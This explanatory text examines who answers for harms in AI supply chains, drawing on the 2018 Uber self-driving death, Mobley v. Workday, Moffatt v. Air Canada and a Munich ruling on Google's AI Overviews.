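- **Data.** Suppliers collect text and pay people to write and grade sample answers. They know their sources and the instructions they gave the graders, and they can remove a source or correct a grade. They pass on files and a licence, but rarely a full account of what the files contain.
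- **Base model.** A developer trains a general-purpose model on this material. It knows how the model did in its own tests and can retrain it or forbid certain uses, but has no idea that a bank will use it to advise people in financial difficulty. It passes on access to the model, with general documentation.
- **Fine-tuning.** A software firm trains the model further on a small set of banking conversations. It can change the model's tone and which questions it declines, and may weaken a safeguard by accident. It usually cannot inspect the original data. It passes on the altered model and its scores on banking questions.
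- **Retrieval.** A search program finds relevant passages in the bank's documents and adds them to the customer's question. Whoever runs it knows which documents it covers and can update them. The program passes a few passages to the model, which may not be able to tell that one is out of date.
- **Application.** Another firm writes the model's standing instructions, builds the chat window and decides when to transfer a customer to a member of staff. It can read the conversations and add checks, but cannot see why the model gave a particular answer. It passes on a finished product and a contract.
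- **Deployer.** The bank knows its own rules and hears the complaints. It can restrict the assistant, have staff check its answers or switch it off, but it cannot retrain the base model. It passes an answer to the customer.

A bank's assistant tells a customer that she cannot pause her repayments, citing a policy the bank dropped in March. Perhaps the bank left the old policy in its files, or the search program had not been updated, or the model had both versions and used the wrong one. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) describe the general difficulty in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*. Developers know how their models tend to fail but not how customers will use them, while the organisation using a system knows how it will be used but not how it is likely to fail. Suppliers often keep what they know confidential. Some risks are unknown to everyone because they arise only when the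 parts work together.

### When every supplier meets its target

A system can also perform badly when every part is as good as its supplier promised. Suppose the bank's assistant takes phone calls, and four components handle each call in turn. One transcribes the customer's words, one finds the policy, one writes the answer and one records the result on her account. In separate tests they are correct 98, 97, 96 and 95 per cent of the time. Assume that any single mistake spoils the result and that the errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one component makes a mistake by another neither more nor less likely. The chance that a call goes right is then

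0.98 × 0.97 × 0.96 × 0.95 ≈ 0.87.

About 133 calls in every 1,000 go wrong, although no component makes a mistake in more than 50. The transcriber is the first to fail in 20 of the 133, the search in about 29, the writing in 38 and the recording in 46. The bank sees only the 133 wrong results, and it cannot tell which component failed first unless it has logged every step. For the whole system to be 95 per cent accurate, four equally good components would each have to be correct about 98.7 per cent of the time. Nobody asked the suppliers for that level of accuracy, so none of them has broken a promise.

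In practice errors are often correlated, because a strong accent or an unusual request may confuse several components at once. If the mistakes overlap as much as possible, 50 calls in 1,000 go wrong and the system is as accurate as its weakest component, compared with 140 if they never overlap. Fewer calls fail with overlap in this example, but the failures are concentrated on the same customers, who may get a wrong answer every time they call.

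Correlated errors are more dangerous when the bank uses one model to check another. If each model is wrong 5 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong in one case in 400. If they share a base model and all its weaknesses, both will be wrong in one case in 20, and the check will catch none of the errors.

### Finding the fault

A component can also get worse without anyone changing it. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, imagine a hospital that uses one company's model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model reads patients' records, and another company's software transcribes parts of those records from doctors' dictation. The transcription company releases an update that works better overall but worse on a few medical terms spoken in certain accents. The sepsis model then underestimates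 some patients' risk. Its developer may not know that the transcription company exists, and the transcription company's test results show an improvement.

Such faults are hard to find, so each company can plausibly blame its neighbour in the chain. Hopkins and colleagues give several reasons for this difficulty. Different inputs to a model can produce the same output, so an investigator cannot reliably work back from a wrong prediction to its cause. Companies also have few shared standards for keeping records across a chain, and a supplier can update a model without telling the organisations that depend on it.

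They distinguish four responses to a harm:

- **Recourse** stops it, as when the hospital turns the sepsis model off.
- **Repair** corrects it, for example by fixing the transcription update.
- **Reparation** compensates those who suffered, who could include the sepsis company as well as the patients.
- **Prevention** reduces the risk beforehand, for example by testing updates together with the systems that rely on them.

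Each response must be feasible, and any company whose help it needs must agree or be forced to help. The hospital can turn off the sepsis model without anyone's help. Repairing the model is harder because someone must first find the cause. Replacing it may not help, since a rival model could use the same faulty transcripts. Patients who sue may have to prove which company was at fault.

If one company owned every component, it could compare versions and trace the fault, but it would have little reason to admit what it found, and the hospital might be unable to drop just one part of the package. With many small suppliers, the hospital can bargain harder but may never learn what went wrong. Hopkins and colleagues drew these conclusions from a hypothetical case, without interviews or fieldwork, so they cannot say how often real companies face these problems.

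### Aircraft and cars have suppliers too

Modularity is normal in engineering, and criticism of it can easily go too far. Widder and Nafus themselves cite studies in which modular software needed fewer repairs and was easier to fix, although the evidence is mixed. Nobody expects a company that makes bolts for airliners to study the airlines' routes, but the company that holds the approval for an airliner's design answers to the regulator for the whole design. Certificates and maintenance records let an airline trace important parts, and when one proves faulty, the regulator can order every airline to inspect or replace it. Similarly, carmakers recalled tens of millions of vehicles after airbag inflators made by a supplier, Takata, began to explode.

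This is a strong objection to blaming the division of labour itself. But Hopkins and colleagues argue that AI supply chains lack the modularity that makes faults easy to isolate. Together with Widder and Nafus's interviews, this suggests that engineers treat models as separable parts when they are not. An inspector can test a bolt against its specified strength, and within that limit it will hold in any aircraft. A base model has no comparable specification for advising people about loan repayments, and its answers depend on fine-tuning, instructions and documents that other companies add later. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can also change it overnight, whereas a bolt stays the same until someone replaces it.

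Aviation and car making also have institutions that most AI supply chains lack. A regulator approves the complete aircraft, including how its parts work together, and independent investigators can demand evidence from every company involved in a crash. AI can be subject to such controls. Reed and colleagues point out that regulation of AI that drives vehicles already tends to require testing and certification before use.

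British finance offers a closer comparison. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates banks' conduct, requires firms that outsource their computing to make sure the supplier discloses developments that could affect the service. The supplier must also cooperate with the regulator and give the firm, its auditors and the regulator access to data and premises. Computing suppliers responded by offering special contracts for financial firms. Reed and colleagues expect suppliers to resist more over AI agents, because they will not want to make promises about behaviour they cannot predict.

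### Dividing responsibility by knowledge and control

Reed and colleagues propose allocating responsibility by how much each organisation contributed to the risk, what it knew, what it controlled and what it could have done to prevent the harm. The organisation using the system would still bear the main responsibility to its regulator. Microsoft, which supplies AI to many such organisations, funded the research. The proposal would make suppliers like Microsoft answerable for more, but it also suits them by keeping the main burden on their customers.

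In the repayments case, a bank that left the old policy in its files would bear most of the responsibility, because it contributed to the error, knew the policy had changed and could have deleted the document. The developer should answer for staying silent if it knew that its model often uses older passages over newer ones. The fine-tuning firm would answer only if its changes made the problem worse. This is fairer than blaming whichever company dealt with the customer last. European Union law and recent court rulings on vendors already divide some duties along the chain.

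The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (2023) advises policymakers to consider how a developer releases its model when they decide who should address harms. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can watch for misuse and withdraw a faulty version, but one that publishes the weights cannot recall the copies, so it has a stronger reason to test the model before release.

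The proposal is weakest when no organisation has both knowledge and control, as in many AI supply chains. Reed and colleagues cite Fraser and Suzor, who argue that others can coherently hold an organisation accountable only if it has both at once. Firms may also prefer not to know about their systems' problems. Reed and colleagues observe that a firm that monitors its system closely collects evidence that a regulator can use against it, while one that barely monitors its system can plausibly claim ignorance. Allocating responsibility by knowledge would reward the firm that monitors less, unless regulators also counted what it could easily have found out.

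Customers could learn some of this by asking. Widder and Nafus suggest that they should routinely question suppliers about consent for training data and the wages of the people who labelled it, as buyers of physical goods often do. They also describe a more demanding approach, in which developers build a system with the people it will affect. One team in North Carolina met community health workers weekly for 19 months, then every two weeks for another six months, to produce a patient intake form for a vaccination project. Few companies would accept that pace for a product they hope to sell to thousands of customers.

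Regulators can also deal with suppliers directly. Under rules introduced in 2025, the British Treasury can designate a supplier as critical if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system, or confidence in it. The supplier must then assess its risks every year, rehearse its response to incidents and submit to an annual review. These rules are meant for failures that could disrupt many banks at once. A customer who gets a wrong answer about her repayments would still have to go to her own bank first.

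## The 2018 Uber test-car death and blame on the human supervisor

Uber's Advanced Technologies Group tested self-driving cars on public roads in Tempe, Arizona, using Volvo XC90s fitted with its own driving system. An operator, often called a safety driver, sat behind the wheel to catch the system's mistakes and take over when needed. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of these cars killed Elaine Herzberg, a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, is the only person known to have faced criminal charges over the death.

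The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). It concluded that Vasquez would probably have had time to avoid or soften the collision if she had been watching the road. It also found that Uber had removed several other protections that might have saved Herzberg.

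### The last six seconds

The car was travelling at about 44 mph in the right-hand lane, and Herzberg was crossing from the left, 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk. The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. From then on the system relied mainly on lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and kept changing its classification of her.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
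|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
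| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The system predicted an object's path partly from its earlier positions, but it discarded those positions whenever the object's classification changed. It therefore treated Herzberg as a new object after each change and lost the evidence that she was walking steadily towards the car's lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian. Even that label might not have been enough, because the software could predict a crossing away from a crosswalk only by tracking someone continuously as a pedestrian.

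With 1.5 seconds left, the system planned to steer around her. By 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and the system detected an emergency. It then delayed braking for one second. Uber had programmed this delay, which it called action suppression, because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The delay gave the system time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the system did not alert the operator when the delay began.

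When the delay ended, the car still did not brake hard. Uber had capped automatic braking at 7 metres per second squared, about three quarters of what the car could achieve on that road, and the system braked that hard only if doing so would prevent a collision entirely. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gradually. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact. Vasquez began to steer away 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and she braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

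Some rough arithmetic suggests how much these limits mattered. When the system recognised the emergency, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg and moving at 19.3 metres per second. Braking at Uber's own cap over that distance would have reduced its speed to

√(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22) ≈ 8 metres per second,

or about 18 mph. This assumes that the brakes reached full force at once, which another of Uber's limits, on how quickly braking could build up, would have prevented.

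The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians. Uber disabled it whenever the automated system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and slowed to below 10 mph before impact in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed its sensors worked perfectly. However, Thatcham Research, a British organisation, tested the same model on a track with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly.

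### How Uber ran its tests

Uber originally put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. In autumn 2017 it gave both jobs to one person, who recorded events on a tablet. Uber told the NTSB that this allowed it to run more cars. The change also meant the person watching the road sometimes had to look away. Fortune (2019) reported that Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, used two safety drivers.

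The group had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations, who had no background in safety management, also managed safety. Uber banned operators from using phones and had a camera facing each of them, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 supervisors caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed recordings of Vasquez, who received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

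Uber knew that people crossed roads away from crosswalks. It used motorised dummies on a closed course to train operators to expect this, and operators told investigators that it happened routinely. Matthias's argument for a responsibility gap is weak here because Uber had foreseen the hazard and its engineers had chosen the rules for delaying braking and discarding positions.

Within nine months of the crash, Uber had changed its radar frequencies so that Volvo's braking could stay on, removed the delay, made the software retain an object's earlier positions, and put a second person back in the car. When Uber simulated the crash with newer software, the car began braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided Herzberg. The simulation doesn't establish that this software could have been ready by March 2018, but Uber could have kept a second employee in the car or checked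 its recordings without any new technology.

### Who answered for the death

At least five parties could have made the death less likely.

| Party | What it could have done | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Vasquez | Watched the road and braked | Pleaded guilty to endangerment; three years' supervised probation |
| Uber's engineers | Planned for people crossing away from crosswalks; allowed hard braking | No known charges |
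| Uber | Kept two people in each car; reviewed its recordings | No criminal charges; settled with Herzberg's family; lost permission to test in Arizona |
| Volvo | Worked with Uber earlier to keep its braking on | No known penalty |
| Arizona | Required a safety plan before allowing tests | Criticism and recommendations from the NTSB |

According to the NTSB, Herzberg also contributed to the crash. She crossed where signs prohibited it, and the methamphetamine level in her blood strongly indicated impairment.

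The local prosecutor, the Maricopa County Attorney's Office, had a conflict of interest because it had worked with Uber on a public safety campaign, as the law firm Jones Day (2019) explained. It passed the case to Yavapai County, whose attorney, Sheila Polk (2019), wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". She gave no reasons, so outsiders cannot tell whether she thought Uber had behaved acceptably or doubted that she could convict a company. She returned the case to Maricopa County and recommended an expert analysis of what the operator would or should have seen.

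Maricopa prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* in the Arizona State Law Journal. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023. At the hearing, described in NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), her lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame and that, with only one person in the car, a crash had been a matter of time. The prosecutor replied that Vasquez "had one job and one job only", which was to watch the road.

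The two sides also disagreed about what Vasquez had been looking at. The authorities said she was watching the television show *The Voice* on her phone. Her lawyers said the show was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat while she looked at a messaging program for Uber employees on her work phone. If they were right, Uber's own communications were distracting her. The NTSB blamed her personal phone, and records show that her account was streaming the show throughout the trip, but the phone was out of the camera's view. Vasquez had told investigators that she was using the tablet, but the tablet's data contradicted this.

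Uber settled with the victim's family (Fortune, 2019), so no civil jury compared its conduct with that of Vasquez, the car's human supervisor. After questioning Uber, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) publicly named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause of the crash and Uber's poor safety practices as contributing factors. But the NTSB can only make recommendations, and federal law bars the use of its reports as evidence in suits for damages. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's tests eight days after the crash. When the NTSB reported in November 2019, other companies could still test in Arizona as Uber had.

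### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that the human operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for a failure they had limited control over, so that the technology's reputation is protected while the operator is harmed. Elish is writing about public perceptions of blame, but she thinks these can influence the law through press coverage and official investigations.

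One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The control room had no direct display of the cooling water level, so operators inferred it from a tank that gave a misleading reading, and they shut off emergency pumps that should have stayed on. Newspapers blamed human error, although managers had ignored persistent filter problems and cut corners on valve tests. Another example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice had blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot had disconnected, so the pilots had to fly by hand amid confusing alarms.

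Elish points out that, under certification rules, an autopilot is working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so if the handover goes badly, only the pilot can have failed. Uber's system similarly reported no sensor or system failures on the night it killed Herzberg.

Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to technicians that it had delivered no dose. The press blamed the computer. Elish notes that the technicians could not have known about the fault, and that investigators had spent months on it before the public heard. In Tempe, by contrast, the police chief suggested within days that Uber was probably not at fault.

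There is good evidence that people are bad at the job Uber gave Vasquez. The NTSB cites studies of industrial control, air traffic control and aviation that found people tended to stop paying proper attention when watching an automated system. Researchers call this automation complacency. People are also worse at detecting failures when failures are rare, so a supervisor can become less reliable as the system improves. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times in automated mode.

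Still, Vasquez is an imperfect example of a moral crumple zone, because she neglected a duty she could have performed. She could have taken control immediately by touching the brake, and nothing blocked her view of Herzberg. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start responding and still prevent the crash. Vasquez spent 34 per cent of the time the car was moving looking down, including one stretch of 26.5 seconds, and she looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. Complacency can explain drifting attention, but Vasquez also chose to play a television show at work.

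The NTSB called Vasquez's distraction both deliberate and a typical effect of complacency, and both descriptions seem right. The 18 operators Uber had already caught suggest it was also predictable. It was fair to blame her for looking away, but her guilt is a poor reason to excuse Uber, which put her in the car alone and seldom checked on her.

### A Florida jury divides the fault

A civil court can divide blame in a way a criminal court cannot. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, switched on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

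In *Benavides v. Tesla*, lawyers questioned whether Autopilot should have intervened and whether it let drivers stop paying attention too easily. In August 2025 a federal jury put 33 per cent of the blame on Tesla, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*. Tesla owed $43 million in compensatory damages and $200 million in punitive damages (Electrek, 2026).

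The percentage applies only to the compensatory part. If $43 million is 33 per cent of the total, the jury valued the harm at about $130 million:

- Tesla's share of the compensation: 0.33 × $130 million ≈ $43 million
- The driver's share, which Tesla does not owe: 0.67 × $130 million ≈ $87 million
- Punitive damages against Tesla alone: $200 million
- Total owed by Tesla: $43 million + $200 million = $243 million

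Tesla had refused to settle for $60 million before the trial (Fortune, 2025). It asked for a new trial or a smaller award, but in February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). The case then went to a federal appeals court, where in July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked for the verdict to be thrown out, or at least for the punitive damages to be limited to three times the compensation, according to the Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技 (2026). They argued that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation. Their limit would reduce the punitive damages to $129 million and the total to about $172 million if it were based on Tesla's share of the compensation, but would change nothing if it were based on the full $130 million.

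The verdict may therefore be changed or overturned, and it is not typical. Fortune noted that judges had dismissed many similar cases against Tesla and that the company had settled others before trial. But the jury held a distracted driver mostly responsible while still assigning some of the blame to the manufacturer. In the Tempe criminal case, Vasquez was the only defendant, and the court could not assign Uber a percentage of the blame.

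### When a supervisor can fairly answer

Companies often promise human oversight of their automated systems, and European Union law requires it for some uses. The cases above suggest that a supervisor needs time, information, authority and training before anyone can fairly blame them for failing to step in.

An alert 0.2 seconds before impact is too late to act on, so Vasquez had enough time only if she was already watching. Supervisors therefore need a job that realistically lets them stay alert, as well as a few seconds to react. Before the crash, Uber allowed operators to drive for up to four and a half hours without a break. It later required a break after two hours and installed a camera system that sounds a chime when an operator looks away for several seconds.

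Uber's system also didn't warn Vasquez that it was having trouble classifying an object ahead. The missing warning matters less than the missing display at Three Mile Island, because Vasquez could have seen Herzberg through the windscreen, while the plant's operators depended on their instruments.

Vasquez could brake without anyone's permission, but she had much less say over how Uber ran the tests. The company did not introduce a procedure for any employee to request a halt on safety grounds until after the crash. She had completed a three-week training course that covered emergencies and the system's limitations, and the NTSB ruled out a lack of knowledge as a factor. Uber later added more instruction on distraction.

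It is therefore fair to blame Vasquez for looking away from the road, but not for the delayed braking, the disabled Volvo system or the decision to send her out alone. Many supervisors have a better excuse than she did. A loan officer may have two minutes for each application, see a score without reasons and need a manager's approval to override it. An officer in that position lacks time, information and authority, so most of the blame for passing on a wrongful refusal belongs to the bank that designed the job.

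## Workday, Air Canada and Google: courts on vendors and on companies that use AI

When an employer screens job applications with software it has bought, a rejected applicant can complain about the employer, which made the decision, or the vendor, which sold the software. Usually the applicant cannot tell which of them caused the rejection. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case filed in California in 2023, a rejected applicant sued the vendor.

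### A hundred rejections

Workday sells personnel software that employers use to collect and screen applications. Derek Mobley is a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), he says he has applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 at companies using Workday's screening tools, and that every application failed. One was for a job at Hewlett Packard that required the same qualifications as the work he was already doing there as a contractor. Another time, he applied at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected at 1:50 a.m., which suggests nobody had read his application.

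Mobley alleges that Workday's tools learned from biased data. His CV could reveal his race and age to them, because it shows that he graduated in 1995 from Morehouse College, a historically Black college for men. Many of the employers also required a personality test or similar assessment, and he says people with depression and anxiety tend to do worse on these.

A hundred rejections sound damning, but their weight depends on how often similar applicants succeed. Suppose a qualified applicant has a 5 per cent chance of passing the first screening, and each application is independent of the others. The chance of failing 100 times in a row is then

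0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006,

or about 1 in 170. If the chance of passing is only 2 per cent, about one applicant in eight would fail every time. Mobley's applications were probably not independent either, since a weakness in his CV could have spoiled many of them. His record is a good reason to examine the software but doesn't show what an examination would find.

### Whether a vendor can be an employer's agent

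The federal laws Mobley relies on cover employers, their agents and employment agencies. Workday argued that it was none of these because it only supplied software. It had not exercised an "administrative function traditionally exercised by the employer", Workday said, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green. Many of the engineers Widder and Nafus interviewed also thought responsibility lay with whoever used their software. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces these laws, filed a brief against Workday.

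In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin ruled partly for each side. She dismissed the claim that Workday was an employment agency, because such agencies find workers for employers and Mobley had found the jobs himself. But she held that a company can be liable as an employer's agent if the employer gives it a traditional function such as rejecting applicants, whether the company does this by hand or with software. Otherwise, Lin reasoned, employers could escape the law by buying a program to do what an outside person could not lawfully do for them.

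Most vendors would still not be agents. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to filter out staff over forty, the spreadsheet's maker has taken no part in the choice. Workday's software, according to Mobley, recommends some applicants and rejects others. A tool that only labels each application "strong" or "low" falls between these two cases and is harder to classify. It leaves the decision to the employer, but an employer with 2,000 applications might read only the strong ones.

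Lin also asked about a vendor that knowingly sells a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, without telling the employers who use it. Workday's lawyer conceded that applicants could sue an employer for intentional discrimination only if the employer knew about the screening. So if the law did not cover vendors, nobody would be liable for the intentional discrimination. The applicants could still sue the employer for disparate impact, which does not require intent.

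Mobley's case now depends on disparate impact. Lin dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination because he had alleged no facts showing that Workday meant its tools to discriminate, but he may ask to restore the claims if evidence turns up. For disparate impact, he has to identify a specific practice and show that it causes a protected group to do significantly worse. Lin had to assume at this early stage that Mobley's factual allegations were true, so she did not find that Workday had discriminated or that it was anyone's agent.

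### From one applicant to 15,000

In May 2025 Lin allowed Mobley to invite other applicants aged forty and over to join his age claim. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm that advises employers, believed this was the first such decision in the country about AI in hiring. But under the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), the only immediate consequence was that applicants would receive a notice and could opt in. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) described the legal test as a "low bar". Workday objected that the group might include hundreds of millions of people, but Lin did not accept the breadth of the alleged discrimination as a reason to notify fewer people.

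Workday also said that it did not recommend anyone. Lin pointed to the company's own description of its Candidate Skills Match feature, which compares the skills in an application with those in the job posting and reports the match as strong, good, fair or low. She found that Workday had not explained why this did not amount to assessing applicants.

In March 2026 Lin rejected Workday's argument that only employees, not applicants, can claim disparate impact under the age discrimination law. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere had ruled the opposite way, HR Dive (2026) noted, so a higher court could still end the age claim. Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, thought the order had changed little. In June Lin let claims under California law proceed because Workday is headquartered there, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias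 Suit*.

More than 15,000 people have now joined the age claim. The plaintiffs have also asked Lin to certify nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability, as Dayton's BIN 1340 reported in September (*Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026). People who fit a class's description usually belong to it unless they opt out, so these classes could be far larger.

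On 10 November Workday asked Lin to refuse to certify the classes and to break up the age group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes both filings. Workday calls itself a vendor that "made none of the decisions they challenge". It says two different companies built the three disputed features, each customer chooses whether to switch them on, and there is no evidence that the features ever scored most of the people who joined. The plaintiffs' declarations describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled one of the features and from nearly 500 that had not.

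This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks. If a feature halved an older applicant's chance of an interview from 6 to 3 per cent, rejections would rise only from 94 to 97 in every 100, and someone who applied to ten employers of each kind could easily get no interviews from either. Detecting such a difference takes records of many thousands of applications. But Workday's point does count against anyone who applied only to employers that never used the features, since the features cannot have harmed them.

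Workday also says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained does not include it, and gave no opinion on what caused the rejections. The company told HR Dive that its tools are not trained to use, or even identify, race, age or disability. An age disparity is still possible, because a graduation year can indicate age. The missing ages make a disparity much harder to prove, though an expert might be able to estimate them from graduation years, with some loss of accuracy.

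Lin is due to hear both motions on 9 March 2027. The main questions in the case stand as follows.

| Question | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Can a vendor be liable as an employer's agent? | Lin has held that it can |
| Can applicants claim disparate impact by age? | Lin has held that they can; two appeals courts elsewhere disagree |
| Did Workday act as an agent for these employers? | Alleged; Lin found the allegation sufficient, not proven |
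| Did its tools score the people who joined? | Disputed |
| Did its tools cause worse results for Black, older or disabled applicants? | Alleged; Workday denies it |
| Did Workday intend to discriminate? | Lin dismissed the claim but left room to restore it |

### An airline and its chatbot

Jake Moffatt's complaint against Air Canada was simpler and was based on a screenshot. Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, and the same day Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that a passenger who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page with the opposite rule. Moffatt bought two tickets at full price, applied for the reduction within a week and spent months asking for the money. An employee eventually admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading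 words", but the airline refused to pay the difference.

Moffatt took the dispute to a tribunal in British Columbia that handles small claims. In the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, treated it as a case of negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that:

- the airline owed its customer a duty of care
- its statement was untrue or misleading
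- it had been careless in making the statement
- the customer reasonably relied on the statement
- the customer lost money as a result

Rivers found for Moffatt on every point. Air Canada argued that the correct rule was on another page, but it could not explain why customers should trust that page over the chatbot, or why they should check one part of its website against another.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Rivers wrote that the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions, the idea for which the case is famous. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and held that a company is responsible for everything on its website, whether it comes from a fixed page or a chatbot.

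Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, so Rivers never considered whether a model had generated the answer or an employee had written it, and he didn't need to. The airline could have compared the chatbot's answers on bereavement fares with its own policy, even if a learning system may behave in ways its maker cannot foresee, as Matthias argues. The Canadian lawyer Barry Sookman (2024) calls the decision an incremental development of earlier law on pre-programmed tools.

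The decision also comes from a low level of the legal system. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, told fellow private-law scholars that the decision analysed the problem "only rather superficially". Rivers ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees. He made two C$10 errors in his calculations, both to Moffatt's disadvantage, so by his own method the damages should have been C$670.88.

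### Google's summaries in Munich

Moffatt was Air Canada's customer and chose to rely on its chatbot, whereas two publishing companies in Munich objected to statements that Google's AI had made about them to other people. When someone typed the name of their online shop into Google, it could suggest adding the German word for "scam". For that search, Google's AI Overview, a generated summary above the search results, answered that the shop was known for dubious business practices. It listed the supposed tricks, linked the publishers to companies they had nothing to do with, and advised readers what to do. It cited a law firm's article that did not mention the publishers.

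The publishers' lawyers emailed a complaint to Google on 2 February 2026. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form. They filled in the form, and three weeks later Google asked for more information.

On 28 May, the Munich Regional Court (LG München I, 2026) ordered Google to stop making most of these statements or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. German courts normally hold a search engine responsible for other people's web pages only after someone has alerted it to an obvious violation. Google argued that this rule also protected its summaries. The court disagreed because the AI had organised the material in its own way, reached its own conclusions and included claims that none of the linked pages made. It attributed those statements to Google, which had introduced the AI and alone could influence its algorithms.

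Google also argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court accepted that users might be able to check, but held that whoever makes a false statement is still responsible for it. It compared the overview to a newspaper's front page, which many people read without turning to the article inside. It added that a summary would be much less useful if readers had to check every source.

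The court was also concerned that the publishers would otherwise have nobody to sue. The owners of the linked websites had not made the false connection, and Google would have had to act only if the violation was obvious. Google could have compared its summary with the pages it was based on. The court did not decide whether Google had to do this before anyone complained, because the publishers had complained and Google still had not checked.

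The publishers did not have to prove that Google was at fault, because they were asking the court to stop the statements, not to award damages. Google had to prove that factual claims were true if they would seriously damage the publishers' reputation, such as the claim that they demanded payment from customers who had already paid. The publishers had to disprove a less damaging claim, that they worked with a certain debt collection company. They offered no evidence against it, so the court let it stand.

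Google told The Decoder that it designs its overviews to "reflect" what is already on the web (*Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026). But the court found that the false connection appeared on none of the linked pages. The injunction is only preliminary, and *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reported in June that Google was set to appeal.

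### Control, testing and proof

| | Mobley v. Workday | Moffatt v. Air Canada | Publishers v. Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controlled the output | Disputed: Workday supplies the features, employers switch them on and make the final decision | Air Canada | Google |
| Who could have tested it | Workday, across many employers; each employer, on its own applicants | Air Canada, against its own fare policy | Google, against the linked pages |
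| What the claimant must prove | That Workday was an agent, and that a specific practice caused a significant disparity | A duty of care, a misleading statement, carelessness, reasonable reliance and loss | That Google displayed the statements and, for some of them, that they were false |
| Result so far | No finding on the facts | C$812.02 | Preliminary injunction, no damages |

Moffatt and the publishers could show what the AI had produced, but Mobley cannot, because applicants never see their scores. He needs statistics about thousands of other applicants to show that the software treated people like him worse. A claimant is therefore in a much weaker position when a company uses AI to make decisions about people than when it uses AI to talk to them, even though being refused a job usually matters more than missing a discount.

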